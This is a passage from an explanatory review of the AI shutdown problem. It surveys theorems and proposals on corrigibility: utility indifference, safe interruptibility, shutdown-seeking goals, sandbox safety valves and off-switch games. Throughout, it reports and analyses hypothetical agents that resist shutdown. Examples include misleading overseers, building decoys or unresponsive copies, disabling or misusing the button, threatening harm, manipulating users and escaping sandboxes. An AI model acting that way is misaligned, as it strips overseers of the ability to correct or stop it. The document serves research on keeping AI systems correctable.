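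It keeps the three conditions of the second theorem and adds that the agent gets some utility at each step and cares only about these utilities and the time of any shutdown. The agent must also be patient in at least some cases, meaning that it accepts a loss now for a large enough gain later and refuses a gain now that would lead to too large a loss later.

Take a run where both of these hold, and compare it with a shortened run that is identical until people press the button just before the later step. Because the agent's preferences are complete, there are two possibilities:

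- It likes the full run at least as much as the shortened one. It likes the full run even more with a loss now and a larger gain later, so it will accept that loss to prevent the shutdown.
- It likes the shortened run more. It likes the full run even less with a gain now and a larger loss later, so it will give up that gain to be shut down.

In Thornley's example, the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. It is also indifferent between shutting down immediately and running for another day without discovering anything. So it will give up 50 facts today if that prevents a shutdown tonight and lets it discover 101 tomorrow. A perfectly patient agent, which values a fact equally whenever it is discovered, would give up 100 facts today to do the same.

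Designers could make the agent less patient. If it demanded more than 10 facts tomorrow for each one it gave up today, it would give up at most 10 facts to stay on. But it would also refuse to build an instrument if that meant giving up 11 facts today to gain 101 tomorrow. Thornley considers impatience promising, provided that the agent would always have to give up more than it is willing to in order to interfere with the button. More powerful agents will probably have to give up less, so this condition will be hardest to ensure for the AI systems that people most need to be able to stop.

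### Which conditions a real system might not meet

An agent that will not interfere with its shutdown button must break at least one of the conditions, though breaking one does not make it safe. People can therefore be no more confident that the agent will leave the button alone than that it breaks a condition.

Present-day systems may not have consistent goals. A language model can give different answers when somebody rewords a question or adds another option, so its preferences may be neither transitive nor independent of the options available. The theorems do not predict what such a model will do with its off switch. But a model that protects the switch after some instructions and not after others isn't safe either, and Thornley doubts that intransitive preferences would help to keep an agent under control. These inconsistencies also make agents less useful, so developers are likely to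 reduce them.

Incomplete preferences are more promising. People often cannot rank two very different prospects, and there is no obvious reason a trained agent must. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and makes such gaps a requirement for safety. But the gaps have to be in the right places. An agent that can't rank music against law but always prefers a longer run would still try to stop people from pressing its off switch. Thornley later proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length.

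A system that cares only about its current answer has little to gain from staying on afterwards, so limited concern for distant outcomes protects people from some present systems. It is much less likely to protect them from an agent built to run a company or carry out months of research, because that work requires the agent to accept losses now for later results.

Designers could also penalise interference during training, to try to break the condition that the agent doesn't mind interfering with its button. Thornley gives two reasons why this may fail. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. It might never block the button but still mislead people about whether to press it, build a decoy or create a version of itself that doesn't respond. The aversion may also be too weak. In the opening example, disabling the switch is worth 2, so an aversion of 3 deters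 the agent. If it later finds an opportunity worth 100, disabling the switch is worth 20, and the same aversion no longer deters it.

### Is catastrophe a special case?

The theorems show what certain agents would do, but not how likely developers are to build them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this gap matters when people use the shutdown problem as evidence that AI threatens human survival. He restates the problem for cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In those cases, the agent must shut down if somebody asks it to, must not try to prevent the request, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He drops the ban on the agent causing its own shutdown, since it may be good for a dangerous agent to encourage people to stop it.

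Thorstad does not dispute Thornley's proofs, but he doubts that they show this version of the problem to be difficult. He first objects to the informal argument that staying on helps with almost any goal. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, may count against resisting shutdown. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. The chess robot is dangerous because it has only one goal, and nobody has shown that advanced AI systems will be like it. Thorstad also considers the experiments in which language models resisted shutdown too limited to settle the matter, partly because none of the tasks in the main study involved serious harm.

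He objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. A request to shut down could affect an agent in two ways.

First, the request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the agent in the opening example now sees a 5 per cent chance that carrying on will cause a disaster, which it values at −1,000. Carrying on is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent prefers to stop. The theorem still applies, but it now predicts that the agent will try to cause the shutdown, which Thorstad's version of the problem allows.

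Second, an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had defied a request. It would therefore break the condition that it doesn't mind interfering with the button.

Both effects depend on the agent's goals. A robot that values only chess would not assign −1,000 to a disaster for people, and it would not mind defying them. Thorstad accepts that his reply fails if AI systems are largely unconcerned with human preferences or badly confused about them, but he wants an argument that they will be. Thornley argues that building an agent that always does what people want is difficult. Thorstad rightly answers that an agent can fall well short of this without being willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. But his reply also works best once a request has arrived, and a capable agent with bad goals could foresee the request and hide the evidence that would prompt it.

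Thorstad raises a different objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations the agent met during training. In a new situation, for any reward function that favours shutting down, there is another equally likely one that gives shutdown's reward to a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, this second function favours staying on. With nine such states, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most one in ten.

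Thorstad thinks it is implausible to assume that every reward function is equally likely, because trained models carry lessons over to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a strong objection to the assumption, but it is less reassuring about a system with far more power than any model had in training, since resisting shutdown may then offer much larger gains. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and others, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

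Thorstad warns that protecting against shutdown resistance can carry a "safety tax", because an agent with no preference about how long it runs may give up valuable work that needs more time. Whether designers should accept that loss depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without the protection.

His criticisms weaken the claim that advanced AI will probably resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but they do much less to show that people could safely rely on an alien AI to accept shutdown. He wants others to defend the premise that the AI may care little about what people want, and nobody can rule that out for an AI whose goals are unknown. People also need to stop agents in less extreme cases, such as when one is emptying the wrong bank account. In those cases, the agent may see no disaster that would give it a reason to stop.

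## Making an agent indifferent to shutdown, or giving it shutdown as a goal

An agent that gets 10 for finishing its task is indifferent to shutdown only if being stopped is also worth exactly 10 to it. Designers can't fix that number in advance, because the agent's prospects change. A reward of 10 is too little if the agent wins a lottery and expects 50 from carrying on, and too much if its project goes badly and it expects only 3. Stuart Armstrong proposed a reward for being stopped that changes with the agent's prospects, so that the agent never gains by preventing or causing a shutdown. Other researchers have instead proposed an agent whose main goal is to be shut down.

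### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Armstrong's method is known as utility indifference. Soares and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent acts once, sees whether people have pressed the button, and then acts again. They combine two utility functions. The normal function *N* scores how well the agent does its work, and the shutdown function *S* scores how well it shuts down. If *a* is the agent's first action, the combined function is:

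*U* = *N* if nobody presses the button

*U* = *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody presses it

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

E is the expected value given what follows the vertical bar. The first part of *f* adds the score the agent would lose by stopping work, so the agent has no reason to prevent the press. The second part subtracts the score it expects for shutting down, which also removes any reason to cause the press.

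Suppose *N* gives 10 for finishing the task, and *S* gives 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on after a press. Then *f* is 10 − 1 = 9. After a press, the agent gets 1 + 9 = 10 if it shuts down and 0 + 9 = 9 if it doesn't, so it shuts down. Before the press, it expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If blocking the button would reduce *N* by 0.5, the agent would expect 9.5 without a press, and *f* would fall to 8.5, so it would also expect 9.5 with one. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, even if it is almost certain that people will press it.

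Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this utility function will never give up any of its normal utility just to change the chance that people press the button. They also prove that, until it sees whether people have pressed the button, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is sure nobody will. This behavior leads to several faults.

### Neglecting the button and misusing it

An agent that is sure nobody will press the button has no incentive to keep it working. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose making the machines halt when somebody presses the button would lower the agent's score from 10 to 9.99. Without this feature, a press leaves the machines running unattended, which *S* scores at −1,000. But *f* then rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent still gets 10 after a press,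 and it leaves the safety feature out.

The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code or builds a successor. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that, under a simple form of utility indifference, an AI might even gain by dismantling the button and using its parts or computing power for something else. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version avoids neglecting successors but still leads the agent to take bad gambles. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, argues that under Armstrong's first proposal the agent would either disapprove of the payments its future selves would use or have no reason to keep its shutdown function.

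The agent can also misuse a working button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10, and *f* would make a press worth 10 as well. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the agent builds it because doing so raises its expected value from 5 to 10.

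This could be dangerous when the stakes are larger. An agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it. If people tend to press the button after something the agent regards as very good news, the agent has an incentive to change those people.

Another method makes the agent treat the chance of the button being pressed as fixed, at 25 per cent for example, whatever the agent does. Arbital's example is an asteroid that is 99 per cent likely to hit Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if, and only if, the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every future without a press, and the agent gives those futures a weight of 75 per cent, so it acts as if the commitment would probably save the planet.

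Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent might avoid this kind of mistake if it considered only what its actions cause. For example, an arm wired to a button doesn't cause a coin to land heads. However, Arbital reports a suspicion that one causal method would make the agent misjudge the world by ignoring real connections between the button and other events. The agent's neglect of the button looks harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it.

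### Indifference against sensible bets

An agent that acts as if nobody will press its button will also accept bad bets on whether the button gets pressed. Suppose it can make a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The bet stays sealed until long afterwards, so it can't affect whether anyone presses. An agent that wants paperclips and uses the formula above accepts this bet even if a press is 90 per cent likely, which makes the expected loss about 900,000 paperclips.

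This example comes from *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which proves that no better formula can remove the problem entirely. The proof concerns an agent with a utility function and an event that the agent should not care about, such as a press. It sets two conditions:

- **Sensible bets:** if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
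- **Indifference:** if one action has higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, however the two affect the event's probability.

Suppose Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care which wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He also argues so well for peace that the king there will probably surrender, leaving that country a 10 per cent chance of winning.

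| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Southland. The two conditions then lead it round in a circle:

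1. By indifference, it prefers to send the same bet to Southland, because that saves the fee whoever wins.
2. By sensible bets, if the courier is going to Southland, it prefers to bet on Northland, which is worth 0.8 instead of 0.1.
3. By indifference, it prefers to send that bet to Northland, which again saves the fee.
4. By sensible bets, if the courier is going to Northland, it prefers to bet on Southland, which was its original plan.

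The agent would pay a little for each change and end up where it started. A similar case exists for every utility function that values at least two outcomes differently. An agent without circular preferences must therefore break one of the conditions, either by sometimes caring whether the button is pressed or by sometimes betting badly.

This doesn't make the shutdown problem unsolvable, because an agent might break a condition only in limited and harmless ways. One commenter on the proof argues that the condition about bets is undesirable. Suppose an AI could raise human intelligence through careful trials, or faster with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. If both plans carry almost no chance of the shutdown button being pressed, the condition requires the AI to choose the virus if it scores higher. The objection is strong because people care how an agent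 keeps that chance low, and a rule based only on probabilities doesn't account for that.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how human interventions can bias agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time. When the robot is caught in the rain, an operator shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator only wanted to protect it from the rain.

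Whether an agent learns this lesson depends on how it updates its estimates of each action's value. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the estimate towards different targets:

- **Q-learning:** reward now + *γ* × the highest estimate among the actions available next
- **Sarsa:** reward now + *γ* × the estimate for the action that actually comes next

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If we ignore this reduction, a Q-learning robot values going outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best action there. The interruptions do not change that estimate, so the robot keeps going out. A Sarsa robot averages over what happens next, including the shutdowns, and gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so it prefers sorting. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by using the action the robot would have chosen itself, even when an operator forces a different one.

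"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. Q-learning and a corrected version of Sarsa meet this definition under standard conditions, including that the agent can get from any situation to any other. Some attempts to interrupt the agent must also fail early on, because an agent that people always stop at the same point might never learn what lies beyond it. The chance that an attempt works can then rise towards 100 per cent.

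Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised planner that no real computer could run. They present this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. But the planner, like a Q-learning agent, chooses actions as if it will always be free to carry out its plans. Arbital describes this as a kind of blindness that an artificial general intelligence probably would not share.

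Another example in the paper shows what happens when an agent is not blind to interruptions. One route earns 1 per step but passes a point where people may interrupt the agent. The other earns 0.9 per step and avoids that point. If interruptions are likely enough, an agent that takes them fully into account chooses the second route, and people never get the chance to stop it. Safe interruptibility removes a bias from learning, but it does not protect against an agent that understands its off switch and plans around it.

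Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether the result could extend to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly without first estimating the value of each action. They added that planned stops, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, may need a different solution because people would want the agent to prepare for them.

### Agents that want to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI a single final goal, which is to be shut down. Its designers would make this hard for the AI to achieve by itself and offer shutdown in exchange for useful work. For example, they could lock the off button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An AI without that skill would do the work to get shut down. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal would act as a tripwire, alerting people that the AI had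 acquired a dangerous ability.

Shutdown also has an advantage over other simple goals, because an AI that succeeds in shutting down cannot do anything more. An AI that wants to make 1,000 paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may go on counting and making more until it competes with people for resources.

Goldstein and Robinson think this goal is also easier to define and train than human flourishing. Designers could define shutdown as computing use below a set level and reward the AI whenever it presses a button in training. But the AI might learn to value pressing the button itself, and disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a similar failure, in which an agent learns to value steps towards shutdown and stays on to collect the reward for taking them. An AI that regarded all its copies as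 itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently.

The AI might also build helpers that don't share its goal. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI would worry about losing control of them, as people do, and would therefore make them seek shutdown too. This worry gives the AI a reason to avoid helpers that could interfere with its own shutdown, but no reason to care what they do afterwards.

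The AI might not accept correction either. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. Their design also offers little protection against an AI that learns a different goal in training and hides it during tests.

### Two sandboxes and four assumptions

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the tripwire with two sandboxes (closed computing environments), one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one and communicates with people through a restricted channel. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, and they place a simple, fast off button between them. The AI's main goal is to shut down quickly without affecting much else, and its second goal is to be helpful if it can't shut down.

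Every ability that worries the designers should give the AI a way out of the inner sandbox. If they fear unrestricted internet access, visiting a certain website could trigger the shutdown. If they fear manipulation, they could let the AI open the sandbox by solving puzzles about what other people think, which would have to be easier than manipulating somebody. In a well-designed arrangement, an AI could therefore reach the shutdown button before it could do serious harm.

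Conitzer's informal theorem states that people using this arrangement will never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a lower set, the escape level, such that:

1. An AI at or above the escape level can get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will build and fully test an AI between the escape level and the dangerous level before trying anything more powerful.
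3. That AI will immediately get out and press the button.
4. People will then stop building stronger AI.

Suppose a single score could measure ability, with escape possible at 60 and danger starting at 80. Developers test an AI at 70, and it escapes and shuts itself down. They stop there, so they never reach 80. The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. If the developers jump from 55 to 85, they get no warning. If they overlook a dangerous ability, the AI may acquire it without being able to reach its shutdown button.

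Conitzer uses the theorem to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be. An AI trained to complete every task might finish its second goal before shutting down, and change the world a great deal in the process. The fourth assumption depends on people, who might defeat the purpose of the valve by strengthening the inner sandbox after each shutdown until the AI went back to work. Conitzer therefore presents the idea as an addition to other safeguards, partly because it may still catch some dangerous systems when the assumptions don't fully hold.

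The AI might also waste time looking for a way out. Conitzer thinks designers could set things up so that the AI does best by giving up after a short attempt and getting on with its work.

### Threatening people into pressing the button

An AI with the goal of being shut down may try to make people press its shutdown button if it can't reach the button itself. Soares and colleagues warn that such an AI might deliberately cause harm to convince them.

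Goldstein and Robinson answer that people could redesign the arrangement after each failure. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself shut down, its designers can stop it and make sure the next version gains less by misbehaving. One way is a slow shutdown, which would cut the AI's computing power until it could do almost nothing, but would not shut it down completely. If the AI expected this, honest work would be the quicker way to shut down. The reply is convincing when the first failure is a disturbing picture, but people may not get a second attempt if the first failure is an engineered virus.

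They also suggest using such systems only to develop and test AI safely, then deploying systems with other goals. Users would no longer face threats from an AI whose goal is to be shut down, but they would lose the tripwire.

In Conitzer's arrangement, an AI able to make a credible threat should also be able to open the inner sandbox, so it would press the button instead of threatening anyone. This is the best answer to the objection, but it works only if the designers have thought of every way the AI could do serious harm.

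If an AI does make a threat, its demand is unusually easy to meet because, as Goldstein and Robinson note, people can always let it shut down. Giving in would end the immediate danger from that system, although it might teach later systems that threats work. Meeting the demand would also be much harder if people had come to depend on the AI. Conitzer describes a system that works well for years, until people can hardly manage without it, and then finds a way to turn itself off. To reduce this risk, Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

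## The off-switch game: deference from uncertainty

If an agent is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, the person's decision to switch it off is evidence that it was about to make a mistake. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown, or that wants it, learns nothing about its work from that decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to work out when the uncertain agent would leave its off switch alone.

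### Act, wait or switch off

The players are a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative. She knows *U*, but the robot has only probabilities. The robot wants whatever is best for her, and it moves first. It can:

- act immediately, bypassing the off switch
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off

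For example, a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down an old tree. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that its owner would be glad, in which case cutting it down is worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance that she loves the tree, in which case cutting it down is worth −20. Acting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she stops the robot whenever the action would be bad. Compared with waiting, the robot would lose 4 by disabling its off switch and acting, and 8 by switching itself off.

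Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. This is because free information cannot make a good decision-maker worse off on average. But the press has to carry information about the action's value. If lightning tripped the switch half the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth only 2 and the robot would do better to act.

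A robot that is sure the owner wants the tree gone has no incentive to wait for her decision. It gets 10 by acting and no more than 10 by waiting, so if there is any chance that she will stop it by mistake, it prefers to act.

The off-switch game belongs to a class called assistance games, in which an AI tries to maximise a person's payoff without knowing exactly what that payoff is. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a robot babysitter told to take the children to the park every Saturday. One week the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door. A robot that just follows its instructions tries to get past her, whereas one playing an assistance game concludes that she doesn't want the children to go.

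### People who make mistakes

Now let the gardening robot's owner choose wrongly with probability *e*, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*

This equals 4, the value of acting, when *e* is 1/3. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing her.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by letting the person allow an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and a higher *β* means more mistakes. If *β* is 5, she allows an action worth 10 about 88 per cent of the time, but one worth 1 only 55 per cent of the time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact limit for this case. If the robot's beliefs about *U*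 follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it is willing to wait only when:

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

With *σ* at 10 and *β* at 5, the robot waits if it expects the action to be worth between −10 and 10. If it learns enough to halve *σ*, the range shrinks to between −2.5 and 2.5, so a robot that gets to know its owner well soon has little reason to wait.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but it would then do less useful work, and this loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

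### A sign error

All these results assume that the robot's beliefs about what people might want are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey shows how much can go wrong if they aren't. In his game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50.

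One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus. This robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about *θ*. It ignores advice to play safe, and then ignores an order to shut down. The faulty robot meets a *θ* of 1 in 5 per cent of games, and each time the person loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is:

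0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

The faulty robot is uncertain, but the risky action scores higher under both possibilities it considers. Carey finds that a fixed rule requiring the robot to shut down on command works better. The person can then begin by recommending the safe action. A working robot takes it, for a result of 1. A faulty robot starts the risky action and she shuts it down, for a result of 0, so the average is 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can reach its goal without passing a point where she can stop it.

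A robot could also test its own understanding by obeying every instruction for a trial period, then continuing to obey forever if it could not predict them. Carey describes a robot that passes this test by mistake because it cannot tell two actions apart. Each time the person chooses the better one, the robot believes that it predicted her choice. After the trial it always does the worse one, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the better action. Carey would rather rely on a small shutdown module that engineers could verify, inside an agent with no incentive to remove it.

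### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a person who always reasons correctly but doesn't know everything the AI knows. In their example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether it has written legacy or modern code. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

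| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. Both do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI then bypasses its off switch half the time, even though it has exactly the same goal as the user and she makes the best choice her information allows.

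Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss. So an AI with no private knowledge can always defer to its user, but it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to control a much more powerful AI through such deference.

It would seem natural to fix this by giving people more information, but that can make the AI defer less. In a second version of the example, the operating system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI has written code of type A or type B:

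| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by always waiting, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, always waiting gives about 1.17, but running code A immediately and waiting only with code B gives 1.33. Under this plan, she can infer that the AI has code B whenever it waits, so she knows to agree on version 1.1 and refuse on version 1.0.

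Communication has similar effects. An AI that can tell the user everything it has observed can always defer without doing worse. But if it can send only limited messages, it may defer less than if it could send none. It may also defer less when the user can send it less information.

Within the game, these plans are good for the user, because more information never lowers the best average payoff the two can achieve. The plans still concern Garber and colleagues because a payoff function may leave out some of what people want. They also consider a user who infers nothing from the AI's decision to wait. More information can lead her to worse choices, so an AI might have a reason to keep her less informed. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

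### Two agents and one overseer

Agents that would each defer when alone may stop deferring when they work together. Agrawal and colleagues describe a marketing manager who oversees two AI agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. The manager makes mistakes, with *β* = 1.

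If the other agent is off, each prefers waiting, which it values at 0.49, to acting, which it values at 0.48. With both agents running, the plan to wait unravels:

1. If both plan to wait, the first agent expects 0.39. It expects 0.41 from acting, so it acts.
2. The second agent now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too.
3. The first agent now expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from acting, so it has no reason to change back.

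If an agent waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. A manager who never made mistakes would not cause this problem, because she would always pick the best available combination. The agents in the example are also only just willing to wait to begin with.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference survives if the value of taking both actions is the sum of their separate values. A small departure from additivity can break it. With *σ* and *β* both at 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, the agent's action is worth 0.55 whenever the other agent acts, and the agent no longer waits.

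### What control over shutdown requires

The off-switch game asks whether an agent will let a person decide, but an agent might also influence what she decides. In *Human Control*, Carey and Tom Everitt use the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window after she tells it to stop. They set three requirements:

- **Obedience:** the AI shuts down properly whenever the person asks it to.
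- **Vigilance:** the AI makes sure that she asks whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off if it stopped.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down does not leave her below a neutral level of utility on average. This rules out an AI that protects itself by becoming indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meeting all three conditions will leave the person at or above the neutral level on average. They also prove that obedience and vigilance give the person a lasting form of control. Even if her values changed, the AI would do at least as well for her as shutting down would, as long as the change did not make her less vigilant.

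Assistance games aim instead for an AI that stops when stopping is best for the person, whether or not she asks. Carey and Everitt show that a user may have no control over such an AI. In their example, a chatbot could manipulate a user into giving the wrong instruction every time and then do the opposite. It would shut down exactly when that was best for her, but if she wanted it to obey her, she could not make it do so.

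The three requirements are hard to build into an AI because the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility function. If designers could write that function down, they could tell the AI to maximise it and would have little need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the person, or penalising the AI for large effects, as Turner and colleagues do. The requirements also permit some manipulation. An AI that cured cancer could still meet them while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as those people were better off overall.

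### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. A gardening robot might have other sources. It could disable its switch, read its owner's diary to find out how she feels about the tree, and then decide. If the diary settled the question, this would be worth 8, compared with 8 − 12*e* for waiting.

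The objection called fully updated deference extends this reasoning. An agent that has learned all it can about what people want has no further reason to defer to them. If it can foresee reaching that point, it already has a reason to stop them from shutting it down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection against the assistance games developed at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded.

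Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with an AI that has three equally likely theories, all of them wrong: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, which rules out the first theory. If the AI guesses between the other two, it can expect half of the highest possible score. Shutting down is better than guessing if the AI thinks that people left to themselves would achieve 60 per cent of that score under either theory. But the AI could also expect to get the full score by resisting shutdown and finding out which theory is true. People would then end up with a world full of red paperclips or yellow staples that they don't want.

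Russell replies that this requires an AI whose designers gave zero probability to everything people really want. A well-designed AI would start with weak assumptions, ask permission and act cautiously while it learned. He also questions whether staying on to observe is a way around the switch. He sees no problem with observing if it is certain to be harmless, but otherwise the AI cannot be sure that people would allow it, so it should ask. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of human values might still give people 99.9 per cent of what a perfect one would, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

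Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers that an AI can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and then acts on an average of its remaining theories. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule that people now know how to write. He accepts that a rule that works is probably much simpler than the values themselves, so looking for one is progress towards an AI that nobody would need to stop. But if the rule contains a mistake, the AI will not let people correct it.

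Russell is right that the objection depends on a mistake in the AI's starting assumptions. But Carey's example shows that one wrong sign is enough, and people need an off switch most when they have made a mistake without noticing. The 99.9 per cent figure is also optimistic, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that leaving out a single thing people value can lead to unlimited losses. Uncertainty therefore gives an AI a good reason to defer when it has misunderstood a particular wish, but a poor one when it has misunderstood what people value in general.

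It is also unclear how to build this uncertainty into current systems. Astral Codex Ten notes that the usual way of training neural networks has no obvious place for an instruction to serve an unknown utility function. Russell replies that this applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future AI may combine deep learning with methods that people can program more directly. Without such a method, an alien AI might not be trying to serve people at all, and would then learn from a press of the switch only that somebody was obstructing it. Nayebi's proposal makes deference a separate objective and ranks it above the AI's task, so that deference does not depend on what the AI believes about human values.

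## Agents designed and trained to accept shutdown

Several researchers want agents that accept shutdown even when the agents are confident they know what people want. Thornley proposes removing the agent's preference for running longer, while others make deference a goal in its own right. Developers of deployed language models instead write down how a model should respond to shutdown and train it to behave that way.

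### Preferences only between runs of equal length

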